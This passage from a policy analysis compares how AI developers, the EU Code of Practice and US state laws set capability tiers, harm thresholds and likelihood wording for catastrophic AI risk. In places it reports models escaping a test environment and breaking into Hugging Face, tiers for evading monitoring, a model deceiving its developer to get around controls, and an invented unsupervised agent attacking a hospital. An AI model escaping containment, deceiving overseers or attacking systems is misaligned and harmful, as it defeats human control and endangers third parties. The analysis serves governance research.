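| 2 | Removal of bottlenecks that stop small organizations from scaling up attacks | Meaningful help, compared with 2021 tools, that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Work broadly equal to a human expert's on long, complex tasks; reliable evasion of many kinds of tests and monitoring |
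| 3 | Working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, without human help, or new kinds of attack from a general goal | Help that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the complete making of a biological threat without human help | Better than the best experts at most complex projects; evasion that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out |

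For cyberattacks and biology, Tiers 2 and 3 closely match the High and Critical thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The loss-of-control tiers add deception and evasion, which the framework treats as research topics. OpenAI calls most of these topics exploratory.

OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as a system that "seeks to quantify model capabilities" and "incorporates risk estimates and other suitable metrics". This is almost the wording of Measure 4.1, but the published tiers contain no risk estimates.

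OpenAI does give a concrete example of a safety margin. It has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the ability it finds in a one-time test as a minimum, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. These practices make its capability measurements more cautious, but they add no margin for the number of attackers or the failure of safeguards.

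After applying its tiers, OpenAI considers the residual risk, taking account of "the scale and probability of harm". If this exceeds "acceptable risk levels", it will not deploy the model without further safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk". This comparison decides whether the model can be deployed as it is, but OpenAI publishes neither its risk estimate nor the acceptable levels.

The Code allows most of this. Measure 4.1 requires capability tiers, Measure 3.4 permits estimates in words, and signatories need to publish only a summary. The AI Office receives the full, unredacted Framework, which may contain figures that OpenAI does not publish.

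The public version of OpenAI's policy seems to fall short of the Code on harmful manipulation. The Code requires signatories to define tiers and estimate probability and severity for four risks, including this one, but OpenAI has published no tiers for it. OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release is reasonable, but the Code lets a provider replace tiers with another criterion only for risks outside those four.

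The rule about unreached tiers may also be a problem for OpenAI. The May document has three cyber tiers, and in September OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If that puts Astra in Tier 3, OpenAI needs a fourth tier to comply, and that tier will have to describe a greater risk than a model that can break into many well-defended critical systems by itself.

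### Does it help to draw the line early?

The argument for setting tiers before a release is that commercial pressure will tempt a company to change them afterward. Meta's 2025 framework let the company change its scenarios after a model had met one, and Anthropic dropped its junior-researcher threshold soon after struggling to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

A signatory can still make changes like these, but it must record how and why it changed its Framework, with a version number and a date, and give the AI Office the new text within five business days. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, welcomed the acceptance criteria in its comments on the March draft, *EU AI Act*, as a way to make release decisions more transparent. Transparency is probably their main benefit, because the AI Office can compare what a company said it would do with what it did and ask about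 the difference.

The main objection is that each provider sets its own tiers. Suppose one provider's tier begins when a model doubles the success rate in the invented example, to 0.2%, and another's begins when the rate rises tenfold, to 1%. A model that raises the rate to 0.3% reaches the first provider's tier but is well short of the second's. Both providers set their tiers early, based them on capabilities and made them measurable, so both may have followed the Code even if the first withholds the model and the second releases it. The common scale that the experts abandoned would at least have made the difference easy to see.

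The Code requires the tiers to be "appropriate" and requires providers to justify them. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art or something better. But it defines best practice as what is "accepted amongst providers" of these models, so the companies partly set the standard for judging their own tiers. If they all chose lenient tiers, the AI Office would have to base any objection on the state of the art or the Act itself.

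The objection is the stronger argument under the current text, because an early deadline determines when a provider chooses its tiers but not where it sets them. Only the AI Office's willingness to reject weak justifications constrains that choice. Judging those justifications takes expertise, and the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

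The AI Office began by sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not name the companies, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

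In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. By October 9, the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control, according to *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026). A week later, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies, and noted that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches.

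These cases are relevant to Commitment 4. Under the Code, a serious incident gives a provider reason to revisit its justification for calling a model's risks acceptable, and to update its Model Report if the incident has materially undermined that justification. The AI Office could then ask what probability the company had assigned to such an escape, and whether "unlikely" was a fair description.

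## How do US state laws define a catastrophic risk?

The EU Code requires a company to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, using criteria the company chooses. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines which risks count as catastrophic but doesn't require companies to keep them below any level. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since adopted almost the same definition.

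### The California definition

SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers of these models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, sets five conditions that a "catastrophic risk" must meet.

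- Likelihood: there is a "foreseeable and material risk" of the harm.
- Contribution: the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to it.
- Severity: the harm is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or else property damage or losses above $1 billion.
- Single event: the harm arises "from a single incident".
- Conduct: in that incident, a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evades the control of its developer or user.

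The first condition describes likelihood in words instead of giving a probability, and the statute does not define "foreseeable" or "material". The third condition sets how severe the harm must be.

The severity condition in California's SB 53 is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Summaries often get this wrong. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, shortens it to "more than 50 deaths" in its synopsis, which leaves out serious injuries, although it gives the full wording on the next page. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* has "50 or more people", which would include exactly 50. It also lists the kinds of conduct as alternatives to the harm, so expert-level help with a weapon would count as a catastrophic risk even if no one could get hurt.

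The law also excludes information that a model gives out if people can get it in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's chatbot, as it could under Meta's 2025 test. The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government too, as well as harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, which matters because a cyberattack can cut a company's market value by billions without destroying anything.

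### An invented hospital attack

Suppose a logistics company asks an unsupervised AI agent, built on a frontier model, to recover missing delivery records. The agent breaks into a hospital network and shuts down equipment. Twelve patients die and 45 suffer serious injuries. Repairs cost $300 million, and the hospital group's shares lose $2 billion in value.

| Condition | The invented case | Met? | A change that would reverse the answer |
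|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | A cyberattack without human oversight | Yes | An employee directs the attack |
| People harmed | 57 dead or seriously injured | Yes | Seven of the injuries are minor, leaving exactly 50 people |
| Property | $300 million, since the share losses don't count | No, but the injuries are enough | Repairs cost more than $1 billion |
| Single incident | One attack on one network | Yes | Two unrelated attacks harm 30 and 27 people |
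| Material contribution | The agent found the way in and shut down the equipment | Yes | Other software did almost all the damage and would have done it anyway |
| Exclusions | None applies | Yes | A federal agency was lawfully running the agent |
| Foreseeable and material risk | Depends on what the developer could have known beforehand | Unclear | |

A summary that mentions only 50 deaths would leave this attack out, because 12 people died.

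The first row shows a large gap. If criminals direct a model through an attack on a hospital, the conduct condition is not met because people are overseeing the model, no matter how many patients die. A model's help counts regardless of human oversight only when it concerns weapons.

The last row is about the risk before the attack. Suppose the developer's tests had shown that the agent attacks an outside system once in every 10,000 long tasks, and that one such attack in 1,000 would seriously harm more than 50 people. If customers run a million long tasks a year, the developer should expect 100 attacks a year and a disaster about every ten years. If they run 10,000, it should expect one attack a year and a disaster about every thousand years. The risk is foreseeable in both cases because the tests found it, but SB 53 gives no figure for deciding whether either risk is material.

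### What developers have to do

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Although the definition is about risk, the developer has to set capability thresholds. In the hospital case, the threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended network unaided, regardless of how many tasks customers run.

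The framework must also describe how the developer applies safeguards and how it reviews whether they are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. SB 53 doesn't define "adequate", and the committee's September analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

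Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. A large developer violates the law if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report a serious incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. Creating a catastrophic risk is not itself a violation, so a company could announce that a model carried a foreseeable and material risk of mass death, release it, and still comply with the law if its framework allowed the release.

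The rule against companies breaking their own frameworks gives legal force to policies that used to be voluntary, but it also favors vague ones. If a company promised to keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 a year, the Attorney General could compare the company's own estimates with that figure. It would be much harder to prove that a company had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the standard in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The fine is also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue.

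The ban on misleading statements may also discourage precision. In the comments on tlevin's *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* (2025), an accurate plain-language guide, one reader objected that companies now have a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts, because silence is safer than a statement that might prove false. tlevin replied that companies must still publish their frameworks and risk assessments. That answers the objection for those documents, though companies don't have to state a probability in them. The law also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which should protect an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong.

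### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Before writing SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis of SB 53. It would also have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, and submit to outside audits. Fines under SB 1047 could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

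Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He set up a working group, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener's second bill drew on its recommendations. In July, the committee proposed amendments that would have added capability thresholds to the bill and required developers to disclose when a model exceeded one and what they had done about it.

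The definition changed considerably between July and September.

| Element | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, excluding share values |
| Event | A single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A single incident |
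| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model carries one out without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | "Limited human intervention" | No meaningful human oversight |
| Information already public | No exclusion | Excluded |

Judged by the number of people alone, the final law is stricter, since an incident needs to harm only half as many. Most of the other changes narrow it. Suppose an AI model extorts $3 million from each of 400 companies over a year, or $1.2 billion in total. The July text would have covered this as a course of conduct. Under the final text, a court would have to treat the 400 crimes as one incident. The hospital attack directed by an employee would also have met the July conduct test, because the model assisted in it. (Its toll of 57 people would have been too low.)

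The July bill also came close to requiring an acceptance criterion, the rule by which a developer decides that a risk is low enough. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer had to publish its reasons for releasing it anyway. The final law omits this requirement. According to the committee's September analysis, the bill's supporters narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. They dropped the independent audits planned for 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made the internal-use assessments confidential.

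### New York's RAISE Act

New York briefly went further than California. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text as first signed, defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages, that a developer's model causes or "materially" enables through weapons or through crimes the model commits without meaningful human intervention.

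That text prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This set a limit on risk, though the text didn't define how large a risk was unreasonable. A developer could therefore have broken the law even if it had published everything honestly and followed its own framework.

The 2025 text also set conditions for holding a developer responsible for harm that another person inflicted with its model. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor, and it must have been reasonably able to prevent or reduce the harm. The other person's conduct had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities. This last condition is stricter than California's "foreseeable", since a developer can foresee many events that are not probable.

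Hochul had already negotiated changes to the bill when she signed it. In her memorandum, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027. The amending act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals and replaces the earlier article. It removes the ban on unreasonable risk and lowers the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The definition of catastrophic risk in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) matches California's almost word for word, including the phrase "more than fifty people".

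Developers and legislators thus moved in opposite directions. Anthropic replaced most of its fixed capability triggers with judgments about risk in February 2026. A month later, New York dropped a rule about risk and instead required companies to publish capability thresholds. Hochul's objection helps explain why, because a company can know in advance whether it has published a document but not whether a court will consider a risk unreasonable.

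New York's law still differs from California's. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks. They have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and later violations can cost $3 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, also describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write regulations, including additional reporting requirements. A New York State Senate bill from May 2026 would require that office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill would bring back the idea of unreasonable risk, which Hochul's amendments removed, but would have a regulator define it.

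### Illinois and the federal government

Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It uses the same figures and the same five conditions as California's law. Developers must publish frameworks from January 1, 2028.

Illinois adds an annual independent audit, which no other state required, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer and must have access to the unredacted documents. The developer then publishes the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following the developer's own framework, so a developer whose framework accepts a high level of risk can still pass.

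Members of Congress have proposed frontier AI laws but enacted none, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### Who decides what "foreseeable" and "material" mean?

SB 53 gives no California agency the power to interpret its definition of catastrophic risk by regulation. The Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Office of Emergency Services can write rules accepting federal incident reports in place of state ones. The courts would therefore have to interpret the definition if the Attorney General brings a case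 that depends on it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance across the United States and beyond. For example, a ruling on "material risk" could influence judges in New York and Illinois, who will have to interpret the same phrase.

The first major incident did not test the definition. SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and Wiener called the narrowing a mistake, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

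- Theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage can qualify only under the last of these. The July 2025 bill would have counted any loss of control that caused damage to "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount, so even minor damage might have been enough.

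The second kind of incident also depends on the undefined words, because harm comes from a "catastrophic risk" only if the risk was foreseeable and material. A developer could therefore argue that a disaster nobody expected does not qualify. In the hospital case, the deaths would probably still make the attack reportable as a loss of control.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In November he sued OpenAI, according to the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing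 and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A court could rule on whether OpenAI misled people about its safeguards without deciding how likely a disaster must be before the risk is "material".

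## How many deaths or dollars make a harm severe enough to count?

California's and New York's legislators decided that a disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, to count. Courts may still have to decide how likely such a disaster must be before the risk is "material". Developers use their own reference points for severity, and some are much higher.

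OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the same dollar threshold as Anthropic's first policy but quantified human harm only as harm to "many individuals". Version 2 changed "many" to "thousands", which made the definition clearer and probably narrower, since 300 deaths are many but not thousands.

xAI (2025), which develops the Grok models, chose a floor close to the legal one. Several other companies use only words. The table gives the wording in each case, taking Amazon's and Microsoft's from the survey by METR.

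| Document | Date | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first policy | September 2023 | "thousands of deaths" | "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta) | December 2023 | No number: "severe harm or death of many individuals" | "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | No number: "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" | No number |
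| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" | "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | "more than one hundred deaths" | "over $1 billion in damages" |
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | "more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property" |
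| Amazon, definition of its thresholds | Quoted December 2025 | No number: "severe public safety risks" | No number |
| Microsoft, highest weapons level | Quoted December 2025 | No number: "a highly dangerous novel threat" | No number |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | March 2026 | Death or serious injury of "more than fifty people" | More than $1 billion |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 | April 2026 | No number: "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | No number |
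| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | April 2026 | No number: "severe scale" | No number |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | "greater than 50 fatalities" | "$1 billion of property damages or losses" |

Anthropic dropped its numerical threshold for catastrophic harm as the states were adopting theirs. Version 3.1 of its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and leaves legal definitions to separate documents. Its examples, existential threats and the destabilization of global systems, don't fit well with one of the policy's capability thresholds, which is about helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. A chemical attack could kill thousands of people without destabilizing any global system. The policy is clearly meant to cover such attacks, but a reader cannot tell how small an attack would have to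 be to fall outside it.

### OpenAI's two floors

OpenAI now uses two severity thresholds: a high one in its Preparedness Framework, and one that roughly matches the legal threshold in its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. In the latter, OpenAI acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk".

The lowest reading of "thousands" is 1,000, and the lowest reading of "hundreds of billions" is $100 billion. On those readings, the gap between the two floors is:

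- People: 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 times
- Money: $100 billion ÷ $1 billion = 100 times

If OpenAI's "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars are read literally, as at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, its minimums are 40 and 200 times California's, which are 50 people and $1 billion. If a chemical attack killed 600 people with a model's expert-level help, or a model acting alone did $40 billion of damage to property, the harm would exceed California's minimum but fall short of OpenAI's.

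The casualty threshold in OpenAI's legal document is also narrower than the statute's, because it mentions deaths but not serious injuries. The hypothetical hospital attack, with 12 dead and 45 seriously injured, would fall below OpenAI's threshold but meet California's. This probably makes no legal difference, because OpenAI gives its figure as one example of a severe harm and says elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as California defines them.

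OpenAI's legal document covers more on severity than its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI presents as the place where its practices go beyond legal requirements. The Framework does go beyond them in its rules for developing Critical models.

OpenAI's thresholds for biology and cyberattacks are nearly the same in both documents, despite the lower floor. If a company derived its capability limits from a limit on harm, as in the invented example where a cap on deaths produced a limit on the success rate, a floor 20 times lower would normally lead to a stricter capability limit. The High threshold may already have been strict enough for an attack on 50 people. More likely, the figure never determined the threshold, which describes what a novice could make, not how many people the result would kill.

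Anthropic has a similar pair of documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's SB 53, covers cyberattacks, the four kinds of weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) also recommended that lawmakers define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. It therefore wants a number in the law but has none in its own policy. The difference is understandable, because a court needs a threshold it can apply and a company interpreting its own policy does not. But people who want to hold Anthropic to its policy need a threshold as much as a court does.

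### Dollars per person

Dividing each money floor by the matching human floor gives a figure that looks like a price on a life.

| Anchor | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2025, Anthropic in 2023 | 1,000 | $100 billion | $100 million |
| California, New York and Illinois | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| xAI in 2025 | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| New York's first text | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |

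The ratio of dollars to deaths in each severity threshold is not a price on a life, because the two limits are alternatives and nobody adds them together. Suppose an attack kills 40 people and destroys $800 million of property. At $20 million a person, the deaths would add another $800 million, and the total of $1.6 billion would be well above California's floor. But the attack misses both limits, so it doesn't count under the statute. The casualty limit also includes serious injuries in California's law and grave ones in OpenAI's framework, so the ratio doesn't compare dollars with deaths alone.

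In 2025, legislators halved SB 53's casualty threshold but kept its $1 billion damage threshold. This doubled the ratio of dollars to people, although nobody had decided that a life was worth twice as much. OpenAI's thresholds, "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars, are too vague to give a single ratio. They could mean anything from $11 million a person ($100 billion and 9,000 people) to $900 million ($900 billion and 1,000 people).

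The ratio measures how hard it is for a purely economic disaster to qualify compared with one that hurts people. On the lowest readings, this relative bar is five times as high in OpenAI's framework as in California's law. The difference matters for events such as a cyberattack that ruins companies without injuring anyone.

### What the number decides

A severity anchor determines only which harms are in scope. The attack in the original invented example kills 1,000 people, so it meets every numerical floor in the table whether the model adds 0.04 attacks a year or four.

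The definition of severe harm also doesn't distinguish among harms above its floor, so that distinction has to come from the capability levels. OpenAI justifies its Critical threshold in biology by saying that a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones could cause millions of deaths, which is at least a thousand times OpenAI's floor for severe harm.

The effect of the floor also depends on what it applies to. OpenAI applies it to a whole area of capability, which meets the severity criterion if one plausible scenario reaches the floor. Once OpenAI tracks biology because of a possible pandemic, its refusals and monitoring will also stop some people who are planning much smaller attacks. The high floor therefore mainly excludes areas where no plausible scenario would cause thousands of deaths. OpenAI adds that its wider safety work covers many harms under the floor, though in the Preparedness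 Framework it promises only to minimize the risk of severe harm.

xAI's August 2025 framework applies the number to individual requests from users. It focuses on requests that carry a risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. The figure does not extend to loss of control, the other main risk in the same document, for which xAI says the exact scenarios are speculative. xAI's safeguards also apply to requests about terrorism and large-scale violence more generally, with no minimum toll.

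### Harms that the floors miss

Small harms can add up to more than a large one. Suppose AI systems attack hospitals 20 times a year and each attack kills ten people. That is 200 deaths a year, five times the 40 expected deaths in the original example, but no attack comes near California's minimum death toll because the law counts each incident separately. OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require the deaths to come from a single incident, so, read broadly, it could count the attacks together as 1,000 deaths after five years. The framework does not specify whether to add them or over what period.

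Slow harms can be excluded for a different reason, even when enough people die. If a popular model gave slightly wrong advice about drug doses, thousands of people might die over a decade, one at a time. That total would pass OpenAI's minimum, but OpenAI also requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, and doctors could notice the pattern and correct it. California's law would also exclude the case, because the deaths would not come from a single incident and bad medical advice is not among the kinds of conduct the law lists.

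Some of the worst outcomes cause no immediate deaths or damage. Anthropic's sabotage threshold concerns an AI system that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, perhaps by tampering with the training of its successor. To compare this with a minimum number of deaths, someone would have to multiply the later toll by the increase in its probability. Anthropic's plain-meaning definition handles such cases better than a death count does, which is probably the best argument for leaving the number out.

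Political harm is the hardest kind to measure in deaths or dollars. In the 2023 beta, OpenAI rated highly persuasive models as high-risk because they could "dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes", but the beta's definition of catastrophe gave no way to measure the severity of that harm. The legal document, which brought manipulation back, has the same problem, because $1 billion in property losses would be a poor measure of the harm from a stolen election.

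### The case for a high floor and for a low one

OpenAI defends its "high bar" as ensuring that the most severe risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". The argument is strongest when rare disasters account for most of the total harm. A pandemic that kills a million people once in a thousand years causes an average of 1,000 deaths a year, so a team that instead spends its time on an attack that kills 60 people every year is working on the smaller problem.

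A high severity threshold also makes a strict rule easier to keep, because the rule covers fewer cases. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model can halt development. If ordinary large cyberattacks were enough to justify that, the company would have to stop often or, more plausibly, weaken the response.

The main argument for a low floor is earlier warning. Suppose attacks that harm more than 50 people happen every two years on average, and attacks that harm more than 1,000 happen every 25 years. Over five years, the chance of at least one attack is about 92% for the first kind and 18% for the second. A developer that studies only the larger attacks will probably have no actual attacks to check its estimates against.

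The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, and suggests that even 50 people may be too high a threshold for learning from incidents. The incident fell outside SB 53, yet OpenAI named it as one of two developments behind its decision to slow down, which included a two-week pause in some training. According to its chief scientist's account in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. A company that underestimates a model's abilities is also likely to misjudge how much harm the model could cause.

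The two arguments mostly concern different decisions. A low severity threshold suits testing, monitoring and reporting because they are less burdensome than stopping a training run, while a high one is easier to defend for a rule that halts development. California's law fits this pattern because it attaches only disclosure and reporting duties to its 50-person threshold.

OpenAI's legal document sets a lower threshold for harm than its Preparedness Framework. That threshold formally governs release as well as reporting, because the legal document also bars release if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The same Safety Advisory Group advises under both documents, and neither explains what the group should do about a danger that is catastrophic under the legal document but below "severe" under the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the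 Preparedness Framework, it mentioned monitoring, alignment and security, but not the definition of severe harm.

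## How likely is "plausible" or "foreseeable"?

The frameworks, the EU Code and the state laws mostly use likelihood qualifiers, such as "plausible" or "foreseeable", rather than numbers to indicate how probable a disaster must be before it matters. A severity anchor such as 50 or 1,000 deaths specifies only how bad the disaster must be. The table groups the main qualifiers by function.

| Job | Wording | Where it appears |
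|---|---|---|
| Admitting a risk to scope | "plausible" | Meta's and OpenAI's criteria |
| Admitting a risk to scope | "foreseeable and material risk" | Laws of California, New York and Illinois |
| Admitting a risk to scope | "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" | xAI's August 2025 framework, about requests from users |
| Triggering safeguards | Capable enough to "meaningfully pose these risks" | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
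| Triggering safeguards | "significantly increases the likelihood of success" | METR's template for companies |
| Triggering safeguards | "cannot rule out" | Google DeepMind's level for models that might undermine human control |
| Triggering safeguards | Could plausibly carry out sabotage | Anthropic's policy since version 3.0 |
| Accepting what remains | "sufficiently minimize" | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
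| Accepting what remains | "to an acceptable level" | Google DeepMind's framework |
| Accepting what remains | "very unlikely", "low" | Anthropic's Risk Reports |
| Accepting what remains | "unlikely" | An example of a probability estimate in the EU Code |

OpenAI and Anthropic use "plausible" for different purposes. OpenAI uses it to choose which risk areas to track, and an area qualifies if a causal pathway can be described. Anthropic uses "plausibly" to decide whether a model has crossed its sabotage threshold.

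Vague words are much more dangerous in the acceptance rows at the bottom of the table than in the rows at the top, because a generous reading there makes a company less cautious rather than more. If a company counts a one-in-a-million danger as "plausible", it studies more dangers than it needs to, which takes staff time. If it counts a one-in-four chance of catastrophe as "unlikely", it may release a model it should have withheld.

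### Two readings of "non-trivial"

Suppose a request to a chatbot might contribute to an attack that kills 1,000 people. One reader thinks a chance becomes "non-trivial" at 0.01%, and another at 5%.

- 0.01% × 1,000 deaths = 0.1 expected deaths
- 5% × 1,000 deaths = 50 expected deaths

The second reader tolerates 500 times as much expected harm as the first before acting. Both readings are defensible. An aircraft engineer would consider a 0.01% chance of a crash on each flight enormous, while people often ignore a 1% chance in ordinary conversation. Only the first reader would act on a request with a 1% chance of leading to the attack.

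The qualifiers also don't state the period or number of uses that the probability covers. In the invented hospital case, the chance of a disaster is 0.00001% per task, which comes to about 10% per year at a million tasks a year. Both figures describe the same risk, but a developer could call the first immaterial and could hardly say that of the second. SB 53 does not specify which one a court should consider.

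### Sherman Kent's odds

Intelligence agencies ran into this problem long before AI companies did. In March 1951, a joint estimate by US intelligence agencies called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw such documents. According to his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days after the estimate appeared what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had taken it to mean much lower odds.

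Kent then asked the other Board members what they had meant when they agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from odds of 20 to 80 to odds of 80 to 20. He found this more disturbing than the misunderstanding with the State Department, because the people who wrote the estimate had only seemed to agree.

He and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of odds. They first chose 11 phrases and gave each a number, but their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They started again from the numbers and settled on five bands, each with a margin. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points.

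Kent reserved "possible" for events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate. He barred writers from modifying the word, which ruled out "serious possibility". OpenAI's "plausible" works much like Kent's "possible", because it marks a danger as worth planning for without giving any odds. The law's "foreseeable and material risk" is closer to "serious possibility", because "material" suggests a probability without specifying one.

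The table also shows that a reassuring word can describe a substantial risk. In Kent's usage, calling Fidel Castro "unlikely" to try to shoot down an American spy plane before November 1965 meant there was about a 25% chance that he would. Few people would be reassured to hear that an AI model was "unlikely" to cause a catastrophe if the word meant a chance of about 25%.

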